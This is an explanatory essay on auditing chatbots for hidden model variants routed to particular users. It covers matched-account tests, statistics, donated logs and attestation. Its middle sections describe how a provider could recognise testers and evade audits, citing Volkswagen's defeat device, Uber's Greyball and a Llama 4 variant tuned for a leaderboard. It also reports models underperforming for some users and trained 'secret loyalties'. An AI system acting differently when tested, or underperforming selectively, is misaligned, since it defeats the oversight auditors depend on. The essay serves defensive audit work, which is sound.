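A tester who has no reference model can open two ChatGPT accounts, ask both the same question and use one account as the reference for the other. The null hypothesis is that both accounts' answers come from the same distribution. The method suits cases like the tax inspector's, where only some accounts get the variant. It can't reveal a change that reaches every user, because both accounts would have it.

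### One account more than the experiment seems to need

The design comes from research on search engines. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) measured how much Google and Bing personalized their results. They created *matched accounts*, test accounts that are alike except for the one attribute under study, and had them all run the same 120 searches every day for 30 days.

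To test whether gender mattered, they opened a male account, an account marked "other" and, as a control, two identical female accounts. Any difference between the two female accounts' results was noise, so a difference between the male and female accounts counted as personalisation only if it was larger than that noise.

Identical accounts got different results for several reasons. The search engines constantly updated their indexes, ran A/B tests, and used data centres that returned inconsistent results. On Google, one search could also affect the results of the next. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters from an address in Boston, the results included shops in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. They also sent each search from all accounts at the same moment and from neighbouring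 network addresses.

Only the location of the machine and whether the user was logged in had an effect. The age and gender in a profile had no measurable effect, and neither did a month of searching and clicking like a member of a particular demographic group.

Tests with real people's accounts gave different results. Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, and repeated each of their searches at the same time from two fresh accounts. After subtracting the noise between the fresh accounts, they attributed differences in 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalisation. Most of the Google differences were related to location, even though all the searches reached Google from the same IP address, so Google was probably using information it already had about the account holders. Finding no difference between newly created accounts is therefore weak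 evidence about the results that long-time users receive.

### Setting up a chatbot test

The same design works for a chatbot, with a few changes:

1. Choose one attribute, such as country or employer. Write down the prompts, the scoring rule and the threshold before collecting any answers.
2. Open at least four accounts for each value of the attribute, on the same plan and at about the same time. Check that the product has put them all in the same age category.
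3. Turn off memory, custom instructions, web search and other tools, and select the same model and effort level everywhere.
4. Shuffle the prompts before each round. Have every account open a new chat and send the same prompt at the same moment.
5. Compare the identical accounts with one another to measure the noise.
6. Compare the groups, using a scorer who doesn't know which account produced which answer.

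The tester needs several accounts in each group because companies assign experiments by account. Suppose she opens three accounts in each of two countries, and all three in one country score lower than all three in the other. If country made no difference, there would be 20 equally likely ways to split the six scores between the countries, and two of those would separate the countries completely, so she would see this result by chance 10% of the time. With four accounts in each country the chance falls to 2.9% (2 in 70), and with five to 0.8% (2 in 252). Sending more prompts from the same accounts doesn't change these figures.

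Memory has to be off because accounts can accumulate different memories without users requesting it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory in donated logs and found that users had requested only 4.64% of them. ChatGPT saved the rest from ordinary conversation. Many users also don't know about the settings. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development, only 12 of the 20 participants were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

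Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026 for their paper *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. As a check, they asked the same 200 questions about social bias three times from each of three identical accounts per provider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 83.5% and 84.1% across its three accounts. ChatGPT's fast model scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%.

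The gap between the ChatGPT accounts could come from chance (p = 0.08) or from an experiment. A tester who had opened only two of those accounts, one in a man's name and one in a woman's, might have reported a three-point gender gap. The check could also miss small differences, because with about 600 answers per account, a comparison of two accounts would reliably detect only those of more than about four points.

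One study's main finding was that chat interfaces scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than the matching APIs across seven systems and nine benchmarks, which is another reason to compare apps with apps. Neither adding leaked or publicly circulated system prompts nor changing the sampling settings closed the gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same model, so the cause is unknown.

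Location is the hardest attribute to fake. A VPN can help, but different VPN services route traffic differently. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), which studied web traffic rather than chatbots, found that the choice of VPN significantly affected which servers answered in eight of 14 countries. Hannák and colleagues found that Google treated nine of the 22 machines they rented in Virginia as if they were in Britain. A tester who compares France with Germany should therefore use at least two VPN services in each country, or preferably ask people who live there to run the tests.

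Some accounts will also be lost. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports deploying 826 of 1,120 planned test accounts; the others failed verification at sign-up. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), TikTok banned an account that had signed up in the United States and then appeared to be somewhere else. If one group loses more accounts than another, the remaining accounts may no longer match.

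### Comparing whole answers or scoring one behaviour

The two-sample tests researchers developed for checking resellers also work here, with the second account's answers in place of the reference model's. They can detect any kind of difference, including one the tester hadn't thought of. But they will also detect a friendlier tone that the company is trying out on some accounts, and they can miss a slant on one subject among many.

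A tester can instead score a particular behaviour, such as how often the chatbot refuses, how favourably it describes a named politician, or how many security flaws its code contains. If she picks the right behaviour, this takes fewer answers, and the result is easy to explain to a journalist or a court. If she picks the wrong one, she will find nothing. A tester who suspects a specific difference should therefore score that behaviour. Otherwise, she can start with a test of whole answers, read the prompts on which the accounts differ most, and then score whatever she finds on new prompts.

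Refusals are the easiest behaviour to score, but a slanted variant may never refuse. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses or changes the subject, from "soft" censorship, in which it answers but leaves out notable facts. To measure soft censorship about the copper mine, a tester could list ten established facts, such as a past spill or a fine, and count how many appear in each answer.

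Stance is harder to score because some accounts may get a generally more cheerful variant. Comparing the suspect mine with other mines within each account removes this effect. Let *s* be the average rating of how seriously the answers treat the risk to drinking water, from 1 to 5. For accounts A and B, the tester calculates

$$\Delta = (s_{A,\text{suspect}} - s_{A,\text{others}}) - (s_{B,\text{suspect}} - s_{B,\text{others}})$$

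In an invented example, an official's account averages 2.1 for the suspect mine and 3.4 for the others, while an outsider's account averages 3.3 and 3.5. Δ is −1.3 − (−0.2), or −1.1. If the official's variant gave more favorable answers about every mine, both of that account's averages would fall by similar amounts and Δ would stay near zero.

The scorer, which is usually another AI model, also makes mistakes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, examined whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. The researchers had a model judge pairs of answers to the same request, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's. When they told the judge which answer belonged to which name, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names. They had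 to hide the names and make the judge work out which answer a stereotype would assign to whom.

Eloundou and colleagues also had to correct for random variation. One request asked for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or engineering. If a woman's name and a man's name each got either kind of answer half the time, the woman would get education and the man engineering in 25% of pairs, which looks like a stereotype, and the reverse would happen in another 25%. So they subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero here. If the woman got education 60% of the time and the man 40%, the stereotyped rate would be 36%, the reverse rate 16% and the net score 20 points.

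### Answers that change with the user

Two people can get different answers even without routing, because a single model's output can change with the information it's given about the user. Several studies have measured this.

Eloundou and colleagues regenerated answers to 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus users under different names and detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The rate was higher when a model had more freedom, exceeding 2% when users asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a story. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. OpenAI was studying its own product with private data, so outsiders can't repeat the exact analysis, but they can use the method on any model that receives a name.

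Describing the user in more detail had a stronger effect on some older models. For *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and sent them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3. Claude refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner who wasn't a native English speaker, and 3.61% when there was no biography. It also withheld answers on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy from some of these users, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. The biographies were partly written by AI and rather caricatured, which may have exaggerated the effect.

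*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models infer users' race, gender and age from word choice, even when users don't state them, and that this changes the models' medical advice and salary recommendations. A tester who lets volunteers phrase a question in their own words will measure this effect along with any effect of routing.

In the best-known case, the security company CrowdStrike gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt. Without these details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2%, according to its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for the spiritual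 movement Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In another test, an app for a Uyghur community had no working login protection, so anyone could open its administration page. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an earlier summary of press coverage, suggested a larger effect, with nearly twice as many flaws for some groups. CrowdStrike's own report is the better source because it describes the method and gives the baseline.

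CrowdStrike ran the published weights on its own machines, so no DeepSeek router or filter could have caused the result. Anyone who ran the same weights with the same prompt would have the same problem. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow the Chinese government's line may have led it to associate these groups with negative behaviour in general.

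A filter outside the model can produce similar differences. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot moderated 93% of English prompts about the European elections but only 23% of Greek ones. For prompts about the American elections, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft intended this or lacked the data to moderate some languages.

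### Telling context from routing

The simplest way to tell whether different answers come from the text or the account is to send the same text from both accounts. Suppose an official's account gets reassuring answers about a mine and an outsider's doesn't. The tester has both send the same neutral question, first alone and then with the sentence "I work at the environment ministry." If the answers become reassuring whenever the sentence appears, whichever account sends it, the text is the cause. If only the official gets reassuring answers to the neutral question, the cause is something attached to the account.

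| Result of the swap | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The difference follows the text | The model reacts to context, or a topic rule or filter reads the text | Run the weights if they are public; otherwise look for a different model name or an error code |
| The difference follows the account but disappears with memory and profile empty | The serving layer passes stored facts to the model | Paste the same facts into the other account |
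| The difference follows the account even with an empty profile, in every account of the group | A routing rule or configuration tied to the attribute | Compare it with the company's published rules, including any national edition |
| Identical accounts differ | An experiment, a staged rollout or a fault | Add accounts and repeat the test some weeks later |

In the first two rows, ChatGPT gives the model stored information about the user, which is easy to confuse with routing. Eloundou and colleagues supplied names through Memory and through Custom Instructions, and the stereotype scores from the two methods were correlated at r = 0.97. Pasting one account's profile into another is therefore a reasonable test of whether the profile explains the difference in their answers.

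A tester may be unable to resolve the first row for a closed model. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audited seven models, running some locally and reaching others through APIs. It limited its conclusions to the behaviour that users encounter, because a provider can add instructions or filters that outsiders cannot see.

A reaction to context can still have been planted deliberately. The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models were in the weights and activated when a user expressed certain views. A swap test would correctly classify such a loyalty as a reaction to text. That result shows the auditor where to look for the cause, but she still has to judge whether someone put it there.

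### How many accounts to open

A rule may also target accounts at random, or by an attribute that the tester hasn't thought of. If the rule picks a share *p* of users at random, the chance that *n* accounts include at least one target follows the same formula as for an experiment's test group:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of users targeted | Accounts for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
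| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small shares, the tester needs about 3/*p* accounts. If paid plans cost $20 a month, 299 accounts would cost about $6,000 for one month and 2,995 about $60,000. If sign-ups failed as often as in the audit that deployed 826 of 1,120 accounts, she would have to attempt about 405 to get 299.

A tester needs 299 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one that receives a variant served to 1% of accounts. If her prompts would expose the variant in a targeted account only half the time, she needs 598 accounts for the same chance of detecting it.

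If someone chose the targets of a model variant by name, no new account would receive it (*p* = 0), and a random sample of existing users would be unlikely to include a target unless it were very large. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to a report that Wang, Baumann and colleagues cite. If forty officials were targeted, a tester would need to sample about 67 million users to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

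Recruiting where the likely targets work greatly reduces the number of people needed. If the forty officials work in a ministry with 400 staff, *p* is 10% there, and the formula gives 29 people. A tester who can guess whose decisions a principal would want to influence should focus on persuading a few dozen of those people to take part.

### False alarms

Testing many attributes and topics produces false positives. If the tester makes 200 comparisons with a 5% false positive rate and the product treats all accounts the same, about ten will show a significant difference by chance.

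The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all 200 to at most 5%. The stricter threshold also raises the number of answers the tester needs. If the two variants answer "yes" to a yes/no probe 50% and 70% of the time, she would need about 235 answers from each instead of 91.

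The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Wang, Baumann and colleagues used for their 63 comparisons, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that the tester reports. She sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

where *m* is the number of comparisons and *k* is the position in the list. She then reports that result and all those above it. Suppose the four smallest values among 200 are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.004, and the rest are much larger. The limits for them are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001, so she reports three. Bonferroni would have kept only the first.

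CrowdStrike's figure for Tibet illustrates the problem. The company tested 121 combinations of details, with 250 programs for each, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. On its own, that difference has a *p*-value of about 0.03 if the baseline also rests on 250 programs. Among 121 comparisons, three or four would look that strong by chance, and CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and chance results would be unlikely to cluster on the subjects that are most sensitive in China. A refusal rate of 45% is also far too high to be noise.

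Testing twice takes less work. The tester can use the ordinary 5% threshold for the first 200 comparisons, then repeat only those that passed, with new prompts and on a later date. If the accounts are treated identically, about ten comparisons will pass the first round by chance, and a 1% threshold in the second round will let at least one of them through only about 10% of the time. A difference that survives both rounds is also less likely to come from a temporary A/B test, which may have ended by the second.

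### Asking real users for their conversations

Some researchers ask users to donate their conversations, because real accounts can belong to people whom a rule has targeted by name. ChatGPT lets users export their history, including data about which model answered, and in Europe data protection law also gives them a right of access to it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations this way from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

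An auditor could search such a collection for model names that appear in only some accounts. The auditor would have to compare people on the same plan in the same week, since the conversations span more than three years and several generations of models. The comparison would reveal an undisclosed safety model more readily than a variant that someone wanted to hide. If the 1,252 donors were a random sample of users, there would be a 71% chance that a rule covering 0.1% of accounts applied to at least one of them.

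The participants aren't a random sample. The researchers recruited them on Clickworker, a site for small paid tasks, and call them a convenience sample. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Willingness to donate also varies. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI chatbot users, single people and those who confided more in the chatbot were more likely to hand over their logs, while people with higher well-being were less likely to. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates, which requires data on the people who declined. An auditor will have no such data for a ministry whose staff ignored the invitation.

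Donors also risk their privacy. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a script in the donor's own browser removed names and email addresses before anything was uploaded, and the researchers promised not to publish the conversations. But a long chat history can identify its author even without a name, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines what others can infer from the anonymised logs of 1,057 donors. Protecting donors can also hinder an audit. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers told donors in the consent form that they could not delete a history on request, because they kept no link between the person and the data. An auditor who found a strange variant in such a collection could not ask the donor to repeat the question.

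Asking people to send a fixed list of questions avoids much of this. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the answers. Users gave up far less privacy, and the researchers could compare answers to identical prompts.

The answers varied a great deal. When asked through the API to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time, while real users' chatbots named it 35% of the time. Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones because recommendations based on invented user profiles usually varied even more than those real people received.

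Answers ordinarily vary so much that an auditor would learn almost nothing by comparing one official's answer with one outsider's. She would learn more by having each volunteering official ask about the suspect mine and several others, once in an ordinary chat and once in a temporary chat without memory. A colleague outside the ministry would send the same questions at the same time. The officials would only have to hand over the answers to the auditor's questions.

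## When the provider can recognise the tester

Every test described so far works only if the provider answers the tester as it would answer anyone else. But the provider picks the variant for each request and can often tell who sent it from the account, payment card, network address or the questions themselves. It could give testers the advertised model and give a different one to people it wants to influence. None of the routing cases described earlier shows an AI company doing this, but companies in other industries have done it.

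### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Justice Department, the software recognised this pattern and kept the emissions controls working properly. On the road, it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a figure of up to 40 times.

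The plan dated from 2006, when supervisors realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limits and sell. One engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not go into the American cars as it stood. Others objected that autumn. In November a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

The software also made mistakes. In 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They made the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, because it doesn't turn when a car is tested on rollers. A chatbot provider that tried to recognise testers would make similar mistakes. It would lose its influence over any user it mistook for a tester, and it would risk exposure whenever it failed to recognise a real tester.

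For years, the manufacturers' own tests of cars already in use and the EPA's surveillance tests, which covered a few dozen vehicles a year, missed the software. The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The road and laboratory results puzzled the researchers, who asked questions. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

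The researchers did not need to see Volkswagen's software, because they could drive the same cars outside the laboratory. The equivalent test for a chatbot is to ask the same question through an official audit and through an ordinary user's account. Volkswagen was easier to catch than a chatbot provider would be. Every buyer of an affected model got the software, so the researchers did not have to find a particular customer's car. The software also stayed in the cars, while a provider can delete a routing rule from its own servers in minutes.

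### Greyball and the watched searches

Uber's Greyball singled out people instead of test conditions. Fortune (2017) reports that when Uber entered a new market, it identified local regulators by following their behaviour in the app, tracing their credit card numbers to institutions that served the police, and drawing boundaries around municipal offices. It then showed them a fake version of the app with nonexistent "ghost cars", so they could not hail a ride and gather evidence against the service.

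An inspector who compared her screen with a colleague's might have seen fake cars on both and concluded that both apps were working. She would have needed to compare hers with the screen of someone Uber did not link to the city. Even then, the screens could have differed for ordinary reasons, such as a driver accepting another fare.

*The New York Times* first reported Uber's Greyball programme in early March 2017, citing current and former employees. Within days, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, said the company would no longer use it against regulators.

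A company can also look for the questions testers ask instead of for the testers themselves. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Japanese regulators were using it to look for scam ads. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators then found fewer scam ads, although Meta had not started filtering them systematically. An AI company sees every question an auditor sends, so it could do something similar with a published list of test prompts.

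### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A provider that supplies a model directly to a testing site can send a different variant from the one the public gets, without having to recognise the tester. Meta did this in April 2025 with its new Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on LMArena (now called Arena), a site that shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by their votes. Testers then reported that the model performed quite differently on other platforms, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta acknowledged that it had used an "experimental chat version" on the site.

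LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. When LMArena added the standard version, it ranked 32nd. The thirty-place gap exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the site have similar scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed Maverick's uneven results on other services to early implementations that still needed work. That could explain those results, but not why LMArena had a separate version.

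Meta had labelled the ranked model "Experimental", so this was poor disclosure rather than a Greyball. The difference was also easy to check, because Meta had published the standard model's weights. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing guaranteed that a ranked version matched the one in a provider's public API. A mismatch would be harder to check for with a closed model.

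"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A provider that can test many variants and publish only the best score gains an advantage even if the variants are equally good. If each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical variants would be about 20 points too high. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, a competing AI company. Arena replied that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024.

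The site has since tightened its rules. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* did not require providers to confirm that the tested and released models were the same. Under the policy of 30 April 2026, a provider that wants a ranking before release must confirm this in writing, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. The score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. These votes are the stronger safeguard because they do not depend on the provider's word. But Arena still allows providers to choose a system prompt, and the votes cover only the variant that answers Arena's requests.

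### What theory allows a tester to conclude

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells each of them the problem is something else, such as their shoes. A company can do the same with software. It decides using a forbidden feature, then builds a second model that ignores that feature but reaches the same decision about this person, and gives the customer the second model's explanation. Such a model is easy to find, since half of all possible yes/no models that ignore the feature agree with any one decision.

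A customer can check that a company's explanation fits her case, but not that the company acted on it. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that she can't detect a false explanation from that explanation alone. For example, if a company tells an official that a safety classifier moved her to another model, that may be true, but she can't establish it from the notice.

Comparing several explanations can expose a bouncer who lies about why he turned someone away. If he blames the person's shoes but admits someone else wearing the same shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people who are alike in every legitimate respect but get different decisions an incoherent pair. Finding such a pair proves discrimination, and they prove that a discriminating model always has at least one. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model does not discriminate.

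They measured how rare such pairs can be, using data on 1,000 bank customers and 30 neural networks trained to judge credit risk. Changing a customer's employment, sex and family status, age and foreign status all at once altered 4.25% of decisions, while changing only sex and family status altered 0.27%. They report that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. For 99%, the usual formula gives about 106 and 1,700. They also warn that a provider can limit the number of queries from one user or block users who send too many.

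Later work examines what an auditor can learn when *manipulation* is possible, meaning that the provider can give the auditor answers its real users would not get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers a provider that supplies one interface for audits and knows both the questions and what the auditor is measuring. If the altered answers meet the required standard, the auditor cannot detect the change, so the audit establishes "the compliance of the interface, not the platform".

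*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the provider never changes an answer it has given and that the auditor knows what family of models the provider uses. She can then rule out every model in that family that contradicts the answers so far, and calculate how much the remaining ones could differ on the property she is measuring. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor compares the provider's answers with the answers she would expect. This works only if the provider does not know exactly what she expects.

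| Work | What it assumes | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Le Merrer and Trédan | Fixed yes/no decisions, each with an explanation | One incoherent pair proves that a hidden feature matters. Finding none shows only that pairs are rare among those tried |
| *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* | One audit interface, and a provider that knows the questions and the measure | How the interface behaves, but not how the product treats its users |
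| *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* | Answers that never change, from a known family of models | An upper limit on how much the provider could still change without contradicting itself |
| *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* | A provider that sees all the questions at once but not the auditor's exact expectations | Very unlikely answers indicate manipulation. Plausible ones may be honest or altered |

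Chatbots break several of these assumptions. They choose words at random, so two different answers to the same question are not inconsistent. There are also so many possible variants that earlier answers put little limit on later ones. These results concern simple decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, so they are better guides to what an audit can miss than to how many questions a chatbot audit needs.

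Godinot and colleagues show that a provider may have to alter very few answers to pass an audit. In their setting, a regulator checks whether a system approves two groups of people at similar rates. Suppose the rules allow a gap of 25 percentage points and the true gap is 26. If the regulator asks 200 questions about each group, each altered answer moves the measured gap by half a point, so the provider has to alter only two.

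The regulator can include some questions whose real answers she already has, for example because she asked them through the public service. Let *k* be the number of these questions, *m* the number of altered answers among *n*, and *q* the chance that the provider fails to spot a known question. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^k$$

With five known questions and *q* at 80%, two altered answers out of 400 give the regulator only a 2% chance.

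Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer a much larger set, say 2,000 questions, while a cryptographic method hides which 400 the regulator reads. By their formula, a provider that wanted to be at least 95% sure of passing would alter about 220 of the 2,000 answers, and the five known questions would then expose it 37% of the time. But a provider that accepted an even chance of failing would need to alter only about ten, the same share as two in 400, and the chance of catching it would fall back to 2%. On three real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In the dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, that chance remained very small even with 50 known questions.

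The regulator must also be able to compel the provider to take part, as with attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. An outsider without that power can still use the idea of the known question by comparing what the provider tells an auditor with what it has already told ordinary users.

### Making a test harder to recognise

Ordinary-looking prompts help against a provider that recognises tests by their content, as Volkswagen's software did. A question about drinking water near a mine, phrased as an official might phrase it, is much harder to identify as a test than a line from a public benchmark. The prompts in the rank-based uniformity test are also hard to identify. But such prompts don't help when the provider recognises testers by their accounts, so Greyball would have worked however naturally the inspectors used the app.

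Real users' accounts are harder to recognise as test accounts because they have years of history, normal payments and a plausible location. They also have the attributes a rule might select, such as an employer's email address. But the provider can still detect the test if 400 people paste the same 13 questions into a chatbot in one week, so volunteers should ask at different times and in varied wording. The tester then has to make sure that the wording does not cause the differences she finds. If none of the volunteers is a target, their accounts show only what non-targets receive.

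A provider that knows an audit is coming could suspend a rule in its serving layer and restore it the next day. Unannounced timing prevents this, but the surprise may not last long. The Japanese regulators, for example, revealed their interest to Meta as they searched. A short test with many accounts at once gives the provider less time to react than a long one, though it may stand out more. Surprise doesn't help against a standing rule that excludes testers, since the rule is already in force when they arrive.

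Several independent testers make it less likely that the provider will recognise them all. If each team has a 30% chance of going unrecognised and finding the variant, and these chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five teams succeeds (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five use the same prompts, the same cloud company and accounts opened on the same day, the provider may recognise them all by the same sign, which would keep the chance near 30%. The Volkswagen case suggests that using a different method matters more than adding another team. More laboratory tests would probably have given the same clean result, but a road test did not. Le Merrer and Trédan also recommend that users observe services together, which helps when a service limits how many queries can be sent from one account.

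Unlike with a new test, the provider could not have prepared for the questions in past transcripts, because it answered them before anyone had chosen them for an audit. A tester can ask the official audit interface, or a fresh account, the same questions and compare the answers. Copies that users saved are better evidence than records the provider supplies later. Godinot and colleagues mention cases in which companies gave researchers data with errors that undermined published work.

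Old transcripts are hard to interpret, though, because the provider may have changed the model since then without intending to deceive testers. Godinot and colleagues cite a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Comparing transcripts from the same weeks reduces this problem, but only the provider's users can supply them.

None of these measures guarantees that a tester will go unrecognised. A difference that survives the checks for innocent causes is still real, even if the provider recognised the tester. But because the provider may have recognised the tester, finding no difference shows only that the accounts and prompts in the test received the advertised model, or something very like it.

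### Accounts that no tester holds

If a rule gives a different variant to forty named officials, a tester who never uses one of those forty accounts will never see that variant, however many questions she sends. Sampling users at random is not a practical way to find it, as the earlier coverage calculation showed. The officials may not notice either, because each sees only the answers she receives.

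In such a case the evidence has to come from a target who becomes suspicious or from someone who knows about the rule. Measurement alone did not expose Volkswagen, even though its software was in every affected car. Road tests raised a question, and then one employee confirmed the wrongdoing to the authorities against supervisors' instructions, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. The FBI alleged that executives in Wolfsburg had learned of the issue that July and authorised further concealment, though the statement Volkswagen agreed to does not mention this. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Its scheme had included lying and obstructing justice, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

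Exposing Greyball depended even more on insiders. The officials it targeted saw an app that looked normal, and people outside the programme had no reason to compare their app with an official's. The public learned of it because employees talked to a newspaper.

One drawback of relying on insiders is that they may not alert anyone outside the company for years. Volkswagen's engineers objected internally in 2006, but regulators didn't learn of the software until 2015. Setting up a routing rule at an AI company could take fewer people than designing and installing Volkswagen's software did, so fewer people may be able to report it. They also need a safe way to speak and someone outside the company who can judge what they say.

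A leak can be wrong or incomplete, but it makes testing much easier. If an insider reveals that a rule covers the environment ministry and concerns one copper mine, testers have two facts they could not have guessed. One willing official and one colleague outside the ministry could then be enough to run the comparison between mines described earlier. They would have to run it before the provider removed the rule. After that, the only evidence left would be the officials' saved conversations and the company's own records.

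## Verification with the provider's cooperation

An outsider can test only the accounts she holds, and the provider may have recognised them as test accounts. A provider that wants to be believed can offer better evidence. It can have its hardware sign a statement about the software it runs, let someone recompute its answers, or show an auditor its routing rules. These methods could expose many covert variants, but a dishonest provider could still get around each method.

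### Attestation

*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's administrators can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the basic procedure. In a chat service it would go roughly like this:

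1. As the server starts, the processor hashes each piece of software and combines the results into one value, the *measurement*.
2. The user's device sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key certified by the chip's manufacturer.
4. The device checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the approved one.
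5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the user's message so that only this server can read it.

The measurement is usually a chain of hashes:

$$M_{\text{new}} = H(M_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing one character of any component changes every later value, so a provider can't add a routing rule to measured software without changing the result. The nonce stops the provider from reusing a signature it collected before the change.

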